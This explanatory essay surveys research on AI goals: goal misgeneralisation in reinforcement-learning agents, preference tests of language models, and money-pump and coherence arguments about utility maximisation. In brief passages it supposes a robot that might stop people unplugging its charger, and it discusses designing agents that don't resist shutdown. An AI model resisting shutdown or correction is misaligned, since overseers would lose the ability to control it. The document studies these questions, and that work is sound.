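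An agent that aims to satisfy the scorer is close to what Turner's opponents predict. But some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the others, which is hard to explain if each was maximising only its own score.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "goal". *Two notions of a goal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates target states, which an agent acts to bring about, from success metrics, which measure how well it has done. After training ends, a system only chooses actions, so the metric that shaped it no longer has to play any part. If a system keeps learning while it works, reward continues to shape it, and its target states may change.

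### Planners that learn what to value

A system that searches through possible futures needs a function to score them. Some researchers argue that in any advanced system this function will have to be learned, because nobody could write it by hand. The two obvious inputs for a handwritten function, sensor data and the system's internal description of the world, both cause problems. If the delivery robot's function gives a high score to camera images that show a parcel on the office desk, the score drops whenever the camera points elsewhere, so the robot would do best to stand in the office and watch the parcel. If the function reads the robot's internal description of the building, the designers have to know how that description represents parcels and vases, and further learning may change that representation. Chess programs avoid both problems because the rules of the game determine how to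 describe a position and what counts as winning.

The same researchers expect a learned function to extend to new situations about as well as the system's other learned abilities, and they conclude that designers can correct it with more examples. They also expect the function's errors to do limited damage. A search for the highest score tends to find situations in which the function is wrong, and they think this would make the system behave erratically rather than steadily pursue a strange goal.

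Critics accept that the function would be learned but reject that last step. Choices that maximise a single function are consistent with one another, however badly the function matches what the designers wanted. Suppose the value function was trained without any examples of parcels on window ledges and wrongly scores such a delivery at 9, when a normal delivery to a desk scores 4. The robot will put every parcel on the ledge. This objection is sound as long as the function stays fixed. If the function keeps changing as the robot learns, the robot's later choices may conflict with its earlier ones.

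Others reply that the argument conflates the reward signal, the value function and the reward model. The reward signal changes the system, the value function forecasts future reward, and the reward model predicts the signal itself. A system can contain a reward model without pursuing reward. For example, a robot might avoid a risky shortcut because it predicts that taking it would earn reward and so become a habit. Finding a reward model in a trained system would therefore not show what the system is trying to achieve.

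### Goal misgeneralisation

If training can leave a system with an aim that merely accompanied reward, this should be visible in situations where pursuing that aim no longer earns reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, which it defines as a failure where an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but appears to optimise something other than the reward it was trained on.

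Their best-known case is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent was still good at getting through the level, but it generally ran past the coin to the end.

In one maze experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those in which the red line blocked its way. The reward was correct in every training maze, but it fitted both "go to yellow things" and "go to diagonal lines", so training did not determine which object should count as the goal.

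In another maze, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. Keys were worth having only as a means of opening chests, but they had come to guide the agent's behaviour directly.

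An agent's policy and critic can learn different things. Langosco and colleagues found that, in CoinRun, the policy (the part of the network that chooses actions) had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value a particular location. An engineer who relied on the critic's estimates to infer the agent's goal would have been mistaken.

These results date from 2021 and 2022, and later work has qualified them. *CoinRun* (2023) calculates that an agent that ignores the coin still touches it by accident in 55.50 per cent of levels. A normally trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better, and its skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. More varied training also helps. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin in a random position in just 2 per cent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an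 agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found them anywhere. Both remedies require the designers to know which two features to separate.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a training method that focuses on levels where the agent's score is furthest below the best possible. It also checks that poor scores come from a wrong aim rather than a lack of skill. In the maze with keys, for instance, no test level had more than three chests within reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys had collected more than it could use.

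Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such stray aims form an ordering. They trained 108 agents with a policy-gradient method. Each agent learned to reach one coloured shape in a maze, and 96 of them then learned to reach another. During training, the agents never had to choose between two rewarded objects. Brown and Young then tested every agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

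They then gave each object a score and tested the formula

P(A before B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(score(A) − score(B)))).

If A scores 1 more than B, the agent should pick A over B 73 per cent of the time. If B also scores 1 more than C, it should pick A over C 88 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. This couldn't have worked for an agent whose choices ran in cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

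So a mostly consistent ranking appeared in agents whose training didn't require one. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after training on the second, and reversing the two stages could change the final ranking substantially. Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas the agent in the earlier maze experiment had chosen by colour. The researchers' scores summarise behaviour, so to show that the ranking is implicit, and not merely as-if, someone would have to find it in the network's parameters.

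### A measure of goal-directedness

Running to the right could be a goal or just a habit. Several researchers have tried to measure the difference. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of generating a policy at random. One picks any policy, with equal chances. The other picks a random reward function and then finds a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The goal-directedness of a policy π is the ratio

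G(π) = P(π, starting from a random reward) / P(π, picked directly).

For example, suppose the delivery robot is in a building with two rooms, the storeroom and the office, and can stay or change rooms at each step. There are four policies, each with a probability of ¼ if picked directly. Each room has a randomly chosen reward, which the robot receives for every step it spends there. If the office has the higher reward, the best policy is to go there and stay, and the same holds for the storeroom. Each of these two policies is optimal half the time, so G = ½ ÷ ¼ = 2. The other two policies, staying in whichever room it starts in and changing rooms at every step, are never optimal, so G = 0 for both.

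For larger problems, Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate the ratio. In random environments with 10 states and 4 actions, policies with high ratings tended to avoid standing still and to visit states from which they could reach many others. A variant of the measure uses sparse rewards, given in only a few states, to identify policies that look far ahead. Xu and Rivera also tested the idea on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. A classifier using the model's internal activations could often detect whether the model's training signal had covered every word of an answer or only one or ten. This result is preliminary and falls short of measuring goals.

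The result depends on which rewards the measure allows. If rewards could attach to moves as well as rooms, changing rooms forever would be optimal for some of them and would no longer score zero. Xu and Rivera say that their definition concerns whether a goal describes a system well, whatever the system's internal structure. It therefore measures as-if preferences. It improves on finding some reward that fits, because it compares how well the policy fits a random reward with how well chance does.

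### Asking language models to choose

Researchers can test language models for preferences by asking them about outcomes, without building mazes for them to navigate. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, swapped the order of the options, and looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. They report that more capable models give more coherent answers, and conclude that current models have emergent value systems that developers should examine and control.

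The preferences a model states depend on the answers it is allowed to give. *Utility Engineering* reported that models value human lives differently depending on the country. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with similar comparisons on two scales. Its answers ranked countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but on a five-point scale with one, it consistently valued lives equally regardless of nationality.

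*Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests whether a model's choices shift in an orderly way as the outcomes change. Its prompt describes two observations about the world and tells the model to answer only "A" or "B". One option stays fixed while the other changes in steps. Some models answer immediately and others reason first.

A forced choice can reveal cycles, a bias towards whichever option comes first, and preferences that reverse when the wording changes. It can't reveal a gap, because a model that must print "A" or "B" will print one even if it hasn't ranked them, like the robot in the first section that chose alphabetically. If the model chooses each option half the time, the cause could be either a tie or a gap.

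A neutral option helps, but a "neutral" answer can mean either that two outcomes are equally good or that they are not comparable. The small improvement from the first section, a slightly earlier delivery (L⁺), can help distinguish the two. Suppose a model picks late delivery (L) and the broken vase (V) equally often, and picks L⁺ over L 90 per cent of the time. If each outcome has a single score, L and V have the same one, so the model should also pick L⁺ over V 90 per cent of the time. If it still picks each about half the time, no set of scores fits its choices, and a gap in its preferences is one explanation. A similar test for GPT-4o would compare 100 lives in one country with 101 in another, where a model that values all lives equally should choose the 101.

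### Testing the axioms directly

Two 2026 studies tested whether language models satisfy the axioms of expected utility. One of them, *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), tested completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and scored models by the share of decisions that satisfied them. Models that reason before answering scored consistently higher than models that don't. The researchers considered the models that don't reason first too inconsistent for economic analysis.

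They then studied one reasoning model, Qwen-3-4B, more closely. When offered a sure sum or a gamble, it switched sharply to the gamble once the gamble's average payout was larger. For instance, a 10 per cent chance of $100 averages $10, so a model that follows this rule would choose it over a sure $5. But when the odds of one option were unknown, Qwen-3-4B strongly favoured the option with known odds. A prompt that evoked fear was also enough to make it almost never gamble, whatever the payout. A utility function fitted to its answers to neutral prompts would have predicted these choices badly.

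Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models menus of investments, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, and had them answer with a single token (a word or part of one). Before choosing a token, a language model gives every possible token a score uᵢ, called a logit. It then picks token i with probability

exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ),

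where the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. Economists have long used this formula for human choices, with utilities that they must infer from behaviour. In models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster can read the scores directly.

This is close to finding an implicit ranking, since the scores exist inside the model and determine its answer. But they are scores for the tokens "A" and "B" in one prompt. They count as evidence of a preference between investments only if they stay the same when the presentation changes, and the models did worst on this. Moving an option to another place on the menu could change its score, and adding a third investment that was clearly worse than another could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. The models were perfect or nearly so on transitivity, continuity and choosing clearly better investments. Their ranking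 of the options was therefore fairly stable, but the strength of their preferences varied with the presentation, which affected choices mainly when two options were nearly tied.

Every model Buchanan and Foster tested was averse to risk, though how averse varied by developer. The reasoning model in *Sparks of Rationality* was close to risk-neutral. The two studies used different tasks, but the models also had different amounts of time to reason. If a model's attitude to risk depends on whether it reasons first, that attitude is hard to treat as a fixed utility function. Buchanan and Foster also showed that further training could set a model's risk aversion quite precisely to a chosen level.

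Their test of completeness measures the probability that the model's answer is one of the options offered. If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.6, "B" 0.3 and everything else 0.1, it scores 0.9. A model that replied "I can't compare these" would lose points for not choosing an option, although that reply would be the best evidence of a gap in its preferences. A perfect score therefore shows that the model follows the format instructions, but not that it ranks every pair of options.

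A consistent ranking may also have little influence on what a model does outside the questionnaire. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) first worked out how each of seven models ranked various outcomes, and these rankings predicted which outcome a model would name when asked. It then had the models write essays, grant-proposal abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translate from Chinese, with either a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome as the consequence. Judges who didn't know which consequence applied found no reliable difference in quality. Other cues in the prompt did change the quality of the work, so the models were capable of doing better or worse.

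## Would a capable system be exploited if it lacked a complete preference ordering?

Tests using mazes and questionnaires haven't settled whether trained systems rank every pair of outcomes. Some writers on AI risk expect systems to do so as they become more capable. They argue that a system with cycles or gaps in its preferences would sometimes give up things it values and get nothing in return, which a capable system wouldn't do. If they are right, any sufficiently capable system would behave as if it had a single utility function, whatever its original design.

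### The coherence argument

The argument goes back to Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, who predicted that self-improving systems of any design would come to represent their goals as utility functions unless something specifically counteracted this. One reason was that goals conflict. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro's talk on the subject, describes a chess program that should also play checkers. Before it acts, it has to weigh one game against the other, and a utility function puts both on one scale. Omohundro also claimed that any system without such a function has vulnerabilities that cause it to lose resources for no benefit. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, develops this claim through a series of worked examples. Its steps are:

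1. If a system's choices don't fit the maximisation of expected utility, then some series of choices would leave it worse off by its own lights and better off in no respect.
2. A sufficiently capable system doesn't make such a series of choices.
3. Therefore, the choices of a sufficiently capable system fit the maximisation of expected utility.

The conclusion is about as-if preferences. Yudkowsky gives the example of a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If he paid $600,000 to save one life while turning down a chance to save another for $400,000, he could switch and save just as many lives with $200,000 left over. He must therefore spend as if he had set a roughly constant price per life, even if he never thinks of one.

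*AI prediction case study 5* objects that an AI won't necessarily be driven to acquire a utility function just because it would be exploitable without one. The AI researcher Rohin Shah and the philosopher Adam Bales have also questioned whether the conclusion, if true, would predict anything about a system's behaviour.

### Pumping pennies out of a cycle

Suppose the delivery robot can use the short corridor, the long corridor or the lift. Its designers couldn't agree how to weigh three criteria, so they programmed it to compare two routes at a time and prefer the one that is better on at least two of them.

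| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | short corridor | lift | long corridor |
| Risk of collisions | lift | long corridor | short corridor |
| Disturbance to staff | long corridor | short corridor | lift |

The robot prefers whichever of two routes is better on most of three criteria: speed, collisions and disturbance to people. It prefers the short corridor to the lift because the corridor is faster and disturbs fewer people. It prefers the lift to the long corridor because the lift is faster and has fewer collisions. But it also prefers the long corridor to the short one, because the long one has fewer collisions and disturbs fewer people. Each criterion ranks the three routes consistently, but the robot's overall preferences form a cycle.

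Now suppose the robot has to book its route through a scheduling program. It has 30 pennies for fees and would rather keep them, but it will pay a penny for any route it prefers. It starts with a booking for the long corridor. It pays a penny to change to the lift, another to change to the short corridor and a third to change back. It now has its original booking and 27 pennies. After ten such rounds it has no pennies left and is still booked into the long corridor.

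In Yudkowsky's version of the money pump, someone pays a penny to swap mushroom pizza for pineapple, then accepts two free swaps that lead back to mushroom. He adds that the penny can stand for wasted time, so nobody has to profit from the loss. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* quotes Omohundro's example of a person with cyclic preferences among three cities, who would waste a lot of money on taxis.

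The pump works if the robot judges each offer separately. A robot that knew about all three offers could work backwards from the last. If it held the short-corridor booking, it would pay to return to the long corridor, so buying the short corridor would leave it with the long one and three pennies poorer. It prefers the lift to that, so it would buy the lift for a penny, refuse the next offer and end up with a route that it prefers to its original one. For this reason, philosophers who defend the axioms, such as Gustafsson (2022) in *Money-Pump Arguments*, look for pumps that work even on agents that know every offer in advance.

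Violating independence can also cost an agent money. Yudkowsky uses a version of the Allais choices in which most people prefer a certain $1 million (A) to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million (B). If a coin toss first decides whether they play, A becomes a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and B a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, and most people prefer B. Suppose someone with both preferences has a switch set to A. Before the toss, she pays a penny to move it to B. If the coin lets her play, she pays another penny to move it back. If it doesn't, she has spent one penny for nothing. She could have saved the second penny by sticking to her original plan, or both pennies by foreseeing that she would change her mind.

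### Do the theorems exist?

Yudkowsky describes his examples as glimpses of a large family of coherence theorems. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the results that people usually cite and argued that there are no coherence theorems, if that means theorems showing that every agent risks such losses unless its choices fit expected utility.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
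|---|---|---|
| Theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey | Preferences that obey certain axioms fit expected utility | They don't mention losses |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that lose for certain | They don't constrain preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It mentions neither losses nor preferences |
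| Complete class theorem | No alternative policy does at least as well in all circumstances and better in some, exactly when the policy maximises expected utility for suitable probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

Yudkowsky considers Abraham Wald's complete class theorem the real argument, though he says he can't reduce it to a simple demonstration and that his own examples aren't proofs. But the theorem can't show that capable systems will have complete preferences, because it assumes completeness. Thornley found a similar gap in Omohundro's derivation, which treats a ranking without cycles as if it compared every pair of options.

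One critic replied with a small theorem about money pumps. Suppose a function gives, for every pair of situations, how much an agent would pay to move from one to the other. If no round trip costs the agent money, the agent's preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the theorem but said it rules out only cycles. The theorem also assumes completeness, because the function returns a number for every pair. The two ended up largely agreeing about what such theorems prove but disagreeing about whether earlier writers had misdescribed the theorems.

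### When an unranked pair costs something

The argument is weakest on completeness. The designers did not rank late delivery with an intact vase (L) against prompt delivery with a broken one (V). Let L⁻ be L with the parcel arriving ten minutes later. The robot ranks L above L⁻ but does not rank V against either.

The robot has a booking that leads to L. The scheduling program offers it a slot in the short corridor, where the robot is sure to break the vase (V). The robot has no preference between L and V, so it may accept. The program then offers a later slot in the long corridor, which leads to L⁻. The robot has no preference between V and L⁻ either, so it may accept this too. It ends up with L⁻, although it prefers L and could have kept it. Ruth Chang suggested a pump of this form in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book.

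A robot that was indifferent between L and V would refuse the second swap, because it would also prefer V to L⁻.

Yudkowsky's example with fruit has the same structure. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is worse than what she started with if she values apples at all. He concludes that an agent who avoids such losses must trade as if it had a consistent exchange rate.

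But an unranked pair is less dangerous than a cycle, because the robot can refuse either swap, and so avoid the loss, without going against any preference. With the cycle, refusing any swap meant going against one. If the robot tosses a coin at each offer, it ends up with L half the time, V a quarter of the time and L⁻ a quarter of the time.

Thornley proposes a rule that an agent should never take an option worse than one it has already turned down. This removes the remaining risk, because once the robot has given up L for V, the rule stops it from accepting L⁻. With the same coin tosses, it now ends up with L half the time and V the other half. The robot's preferences are still incomplete, because it has no preference between V and L⁻. A robot that started with V and never had the chance to take L could still accept L⁻.

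The rule does not force the robot to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its options. Thornley's proof requires both assumptions. Suppose the robot has turned down L and can now get only X or Y, and it prefers X. The rule forbids X if X is worse than L. But then Y, being worse than X, is also worse than L, and a robot that foresaw this choice would never have given up L. A robot without foresight can still lose out, but the cause is its ignorance of its future options rather than the gap in its preferences.

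To show that the gap itself is irrational, Gustafsson has to assume that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. On that assumption, a robot choosing between V and L⁻ may take either, whatever it gave up earlier. The assumption has some appeal, because refusing L⁻ won't bring L back. But Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires, while the coherence argument depends on a prediction about what machines will do. An engineer can program a robot to remember what it has turned down, and in belief-desire-intention agents, earlier commitments already affect later choices.

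Gustafsson assumes that the agent's preferences are complete in his money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity. If capable systems can have incomplete preferences without losing anything, those pumps don't show that such systems will satisfy the other three axioms.

### Choosing between whole plans

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives a formal version of this kind of rule. Part of the motivation is a proposal in *The Shutdown Problem* to train agents to have incomplete preferences so that they stay useful but don't resist being switched off.

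Petersen builds on Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which argues that rationality requires only that preferences be Suzumura consistent, not that they be complete or transitive. Preferences are Suzumura consistent if no cycle of "at least as good as" contains a strict preference. An agent with such preferences may leave some pairs of options unranked, but it could always rank them without creating a contradiction.

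Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans. The agent first discards every plan that is strictly worse than another. It then discards any plan it considers exactly as good as a discarded one, and repeats this until nothing changes. It may follow any remaining plan, except one that was strictly worse than an alternative at an earlier choice. The robot has three plans: keep L, swap to V and stay there, or swap to V and then to L⁻. It discards the last because keeping L is better, and may follow either of the others.

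Petersen proves that agents with Suzumura-consistent preferences who follow this rule never accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain. The result covers agents that make a new plan at every step, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The result holds without this restriction for agents that reason backwards from the end. Computation still limits both these agents and expected-utility maximisers in practice, since 20 successive offers to accept or refuse allow more than a million sequences of replies.

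The rule might complete the robot's preferences in practice, a problem Petersen calls trammelling. After giving up L for V, the robot always refuses L⁻, just as it would if it preferred V. Petersen argues that if the robot knew which offers might come, it is only carrying out a plan that was acceptable from the beginning. Its refusal is predictable once it has chosen V, but that doesn't mean it prefers V. Petersen also proves that no gaps in an agent's preferences close unless it meets options it had never considered. Even then, the number of options it can't compare with one another limits how far its preferences can become complete.

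In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that this just moves the completion to the start, because the agent picks a plan and then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replied that a single choice doesn't reveal a preference. If the robot can choose between L, V and a slightly earlier delivery, L⁺, it might pick V the first time and L⁺ the next.

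Wentworth is right that an observer could fit a complete ranking to one delivery. But the L⁺ test that can reveal a gap in a language model's preferences could still reveal the gap here, if applied to the system's choices over many separate deliveries. Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Wentworth wants to know what an agent will do about its off switch after it has picked a plan, and knowing that it found several plans acceptable at first isn't enough to predict that. Petersen agrees, and says the shutdown proposal needs further conditions on how the agent chooses.

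### Can a system gain by closing its gaps?

Wentworth argued in 2019 that a system with incomplete preferences needn't be doing anything wrong. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a system has a reason to complete its preferences even if nobody is trying to exploit it. They treat the system as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. Their example involves two people choosing a pizza, but the argument also works for the robot.

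Suppose a manager and a caretaker run the robot together. The manager ranks V above L above L⁻, and the caretaker ranks L above L⁻ above V. Both prefer L to L⁻, but the caretaker vetoes any swap from L⁻ to V and the manager vetoes any swap from V to L, so the robot never gets from L⁻ to L by way of V.

Suppose that over 100 days the robot starts with L⁻ on 20 days, V on 40 and L on 40. It gets one offer to swap to V on each L⁻ day and one offer to swap to L on each V day. The vetoes block every swap. If the caretaker and the manager both gave up their vetoes, the robot would end up with V on 20 days and L on 80, and the manager might object to losing so many prompt deliveries. So they agree on a lottery. The caretaker gives up the veto on swaps from L⁻ to V, and a single coin toss decides whether the manager gives up the veto on swaps from V to L.

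| Outcome | Days with both vetoes | Average days with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| L⁻ | 20 | 0 |
| V | 40 | 40 |
| L | 40 | 60 |

On average, the agreement replaces 20 days of L⁻ with 20 days of L and leaves V unchanged, so both sides gain. If the manager loses the toss, the robot now ranks L above V above L⁻. If the manager wins, L and V are still unranked, but both are above L⁻, so a utility function that gives L and V the same number fits all of the robot's choices. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system has a reason to complete its preferences whenever it has a harmful gap, meaning that an option is unranked against two others, one of which the system prefers to the other.

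The argument is presented as a sketch rather than a full proof. It assumes that the committee members expect the same offers, and that they ignore future trades when they vote but consider them when they sign the agreement. If they also considered future trades when voting, they would have to value each outcome partly for what they could later trade it for, and those values could change over time.

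The argument also depends on the robot refusing every swap it doesn't strictly prefer, but a single agent with a gap doesn't have to do this. A robot that compared policies in advance would see that the agreement's mixture of outcomes is better than the mixture it gets by refusing everything. It could adopt the agreement's policy and still have no preference between L⁻ and V. Petersen similarly argues in the discussion that an agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality has no better sequence of actions to commit itself to.

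Some defenders of completeness instead argue from simplicity: for any capable agent with gaps in its preferences, someone could build a similarly powerful one with complete preferences, which wouldn't need a special rule. That simplicity might make complete preferences more common in practice, but it doesn't show that gaps cause losses. The argument that a system must close its gaps fails if the system remembers what it has turned down or compares whole plans before acting.

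### How strong is the pressure towards coherence?

Bales (2023) rejects two premises, first that violating any of the axioms makes a system exploitable, and second that advanced systems will avoid being exploitable. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that the money pump for completeness works for his purposes, because he defines a preference by how a system would choose. His objection to the first premise concerns the continuity axiom.

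Take the robot that refuses any risk to the vase, and so prefers L to every gamble between prompt delivery (D) and V. Let D⁻ be D at the cost of one penny, and suppose this is still better than L. For any chance p of D below 1,

D⁻ ≻ L ≻ pD + (1−p)V.

The robot will therefore pay a penny to avoid a risk to the vase, whether that risk is one in ten or one in a billion. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation. It isn't a money pump, though it may look foolish, because the penny buys a reduction in risk and so the loss isn't certain. He knows of no true money pump for continuity. A defender could assume continuity just to keep the model simple, or drop it and use a more general theory.

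The case for the second premise is that developers will put enormous effort into making advanced systems competent, and being exploitable makes a system less competent. Bales points out that some institutions survive heavy competition even though they are exploitable in theory. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce the same kind of cycle as the robot's three criteria. With three directors, X can beat Y, Y can beat Z and Z can beat X, even though each director's own ranking is consistent. Boards may keep voting this way because exploitation is rare in practice, or because the benefits of voting outweigh this drawback.

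Being immune to money pumps also has limited value. To exploit the robot's cycle, someone would have to discover it, want to use it and control the bookings. It would be easier to lie to the robot about which corridor is free, which could work even if its preferences satisfied the axioms. A language model could also be manipulated by reordering its options, since Buchanan and Foster found that models with nearly perfect transitivity were still sensitive to option order.

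Making a system immune to exploitation also has drawbacks. Effort spent removing preference cycles can't go towards other improvements, such as teaching the system about finance. Maximising expected utility over detailed descriptions of the world can take more computation than is practical, although a machine could approximate it or use coarser descriptions. A system with cyclic preferences might also have reasons not to build a consistent successor. Suppose the robot designs a new version that ranks the short corridor above the lift and the lift above the long corridor. The new version would pay a penny to move from the long corridor to the short one. But the original prefers the long corridor to the short one, so by the original's standards the new version would be paying for a worse route.

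Bales doubts that the benefits of complete immunity outweigh these drawbacks, though he doesn't claim to have measured either. He concludes only that development will probably push advanced systems towards approximate coherence, especially in situations that they meet often or where someone is likely to exploit them. Brown and Young's maze agents, which had mostly consistent rankings, fit this view. Nobody had used money pumps on them, so consistency can also arise from other features of training.

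### Planners and provers

A money pump works only on a system that accepts or refuses trades and can end up worse off by its own standards. A planner like STRIPS has only a goal formula. If the goal is that the parcel is in the office, then L, V and L⁻ all satisfy it. Someone who kept closing corridors and asking for new plans could move the robot from L to V and then to L⁻. The robot's owners would get their parcel later than necessary, but the planner wouldn't be worse off by its own standards, because it doesn't rank L above L⁻.

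If the designers added that preference and left V unranked, the planner could lose something. But a planner can compare complete plans before the robot moves, so it could discard the plan that ends in L⁻, as Petersen's rule does. A cost-optimal planner's preferences among successful plans have no cycles or gaps.

A resolution prover is never offered trades, but it could still waste effort by rewriting formulas in circles, so its ordering of terms has no cycles. Cycles are therefore a practical problem even when no one is trying to exploit the system. The prover's ordering does have gaps, but they do no harm, so an incomplete ordering need not be a problem.

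*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that engineers deliberately build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent locally but don't fit one overall utility function. A delivery robot, for example, might rank routes within each job without comparing the harm of a late parcel at one office with that of a broken vase at another. Such a system would be easier to exploit if it also bought, sold and negotiated for its owner. Its developers would then have a commercial reason to remove any preference cycle that other traders could find, but they could leave the gaps in its preferences if the system kept a record of the offers it had refused.

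## Does calling a system a utility maximiser predict what it will do?

Calling the delivery robot a utility maximiser might not help anyone predict whether it will hit the vase, even if the coherence argument had no gaps and every capable system behaved as if it maximised expected utility. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function, in which case calling a system a utility maximiser doesn't rule out any behaviour.

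### A utility function for any robot

Shah lets utility depend on the whole history of states and actions, instead of only on the state at the end. Take any policy that has one definite action for every history h, and let

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 if it doesn't.

A run's utility is the sum of the scores for its steps. The policy scores the maximum of 1 at every step, and in a run of fixed length, every departure from the policy lowers the total by at least 1.

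Suppose a faulty motor makes the delivery robot turn on the spot whatever its cameras show, so its policy is always "turn". Over ten steps it scores 10, which makes it a perfect maximiser by this measure, while a robot that turned three times and then set off with the parcel would score 3.

The formula needs a correction if runs can end early. Suppose the battery lasts 100 steps and the charger is ten steps away. The faulty robot turns 100 times, scores 100 and stops. A robot that turned 90 times, drove to the charger and then turned another 100 times would score 190, so the faulty robot's policy is no longer the best. To fix this, the formula should award points only until the first action that departs from the policy. The faulty robot then still scores 100, but the one that recharged scores 90.

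These two versions lead to different expectations. A robot that maximised its number of turns would have a reason to recharge, and perhaps to stop anyone from unplugging the charger. The faulty robot maximises only the corrected function, which assigns no utility to turns after a recharge. Someone who hears that a robot "maximises utility" and sees it turning will probably think of the first function and expect behaviour that the robot never shows.

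The same method works for STRIPS, which planned to drive to the storeroom and carry the parcel down the short corridor. The utility function gives a plan one point for each action that matches this plan at the same step. The plan STRIPS chose scores 2, and the plan that uses the long corridor scores 1, because only its first action matches. The function ranks the short corridor above the long one, although STRIPS never compared them. If the designers swapped the two carry operators in its list, the same method would produce the opposite ranking.

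For a resolution prover, the history is the series of clauses selected so far, and each available action is to select one of the clauses still waiting. If a prover picks the shortest clause first, one utility function that fits its behaviour gives a point for each pick that follows this rule. Another function fits its successful runs just as well by giving 1 to any run that ends in the empty clause and 0 to any other. The two functions differ in how they score actions the prover doesn't have, such as borrowing a second computer. Borrowing one has higher expected utility under the second function if it makes a proof more likely, but not under the first. We can't tell from a record of the prover's inferences which function is right, and neither need describe anything inside the program.

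A robot trained by policy gradients chooses a corridor at random, with learned probabilities. Its policy is optimal under a utility function that gives one point to every action the robot might take, but many other policies are also optimal under that function.

Shah adds the example of an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. Nobody can exploit this agent in any particular way, and it is hard to say what exploiting it would mean, since it doesn't seem to want anything. It might even be intelligent in the sense that it could contain a very accurate model of the world, though the model would have no influence on its actions. Shah agrees that nobody would build this agent, but that is a fact about the people who build AI, whom the theorems don't cover.

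He makes a similar point about the warning that a slightly wrong utility function could lead to catastrophe. Suppose a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and its designers mistakenly give 1 to a history in which someone stubs a toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the only resulting harm is a sore toe. The warning makes sense for functions that are wrong about a broad concept, such as whether people care if their experiences reflect reality. Those functions are a small and unusual group, and a system that maximises one already has a goal.

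### Apples, bananas and carrots

Two of the theorem's four axioms, continuity and independence, are about lotteries, so the theorem has few consequences when an observer knows exactly which history each action leads to. It then requires little more than a ranking of histories without cycles, and the observer can always produce one by putting the history that the agent chose at the top.

A utility function over histories is also not a useful summary. With four outcomes, four numbers determine every choice among an unlimited number of lotteries. But a robot with three actions available at each of 20 steps has about 3.5 billion possible action sequences, and the function can give each one its own number. Writing down these numbers takes at least as much work as writing down what the robot does.

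Bales uses a trader to show how far redescription can go. The trader swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple. This looks like a cycle, and so like a violation of transitivity. But suppose the swaps happen at one, two and three o'clock, and the time is part of each outcome. The trader then prefers

- a banana at one o'clock to an apple at one o'clock
- a carrot at two o'clock to a banana at two o'clock
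- an apple at three o'clock to a carrot at three o'clock.

These are six different outcomes, each in only one comparison, so there is no cycle. A utility function that gives 1 to the first item in each line and 0 to the second fits all three choices. If the trader pays a penny each time, an observer can treat the payment as part of the preferred outcome. The money pumps in the previous section therefore show a loss only if the observer has already decided which differences between outcomes matter.

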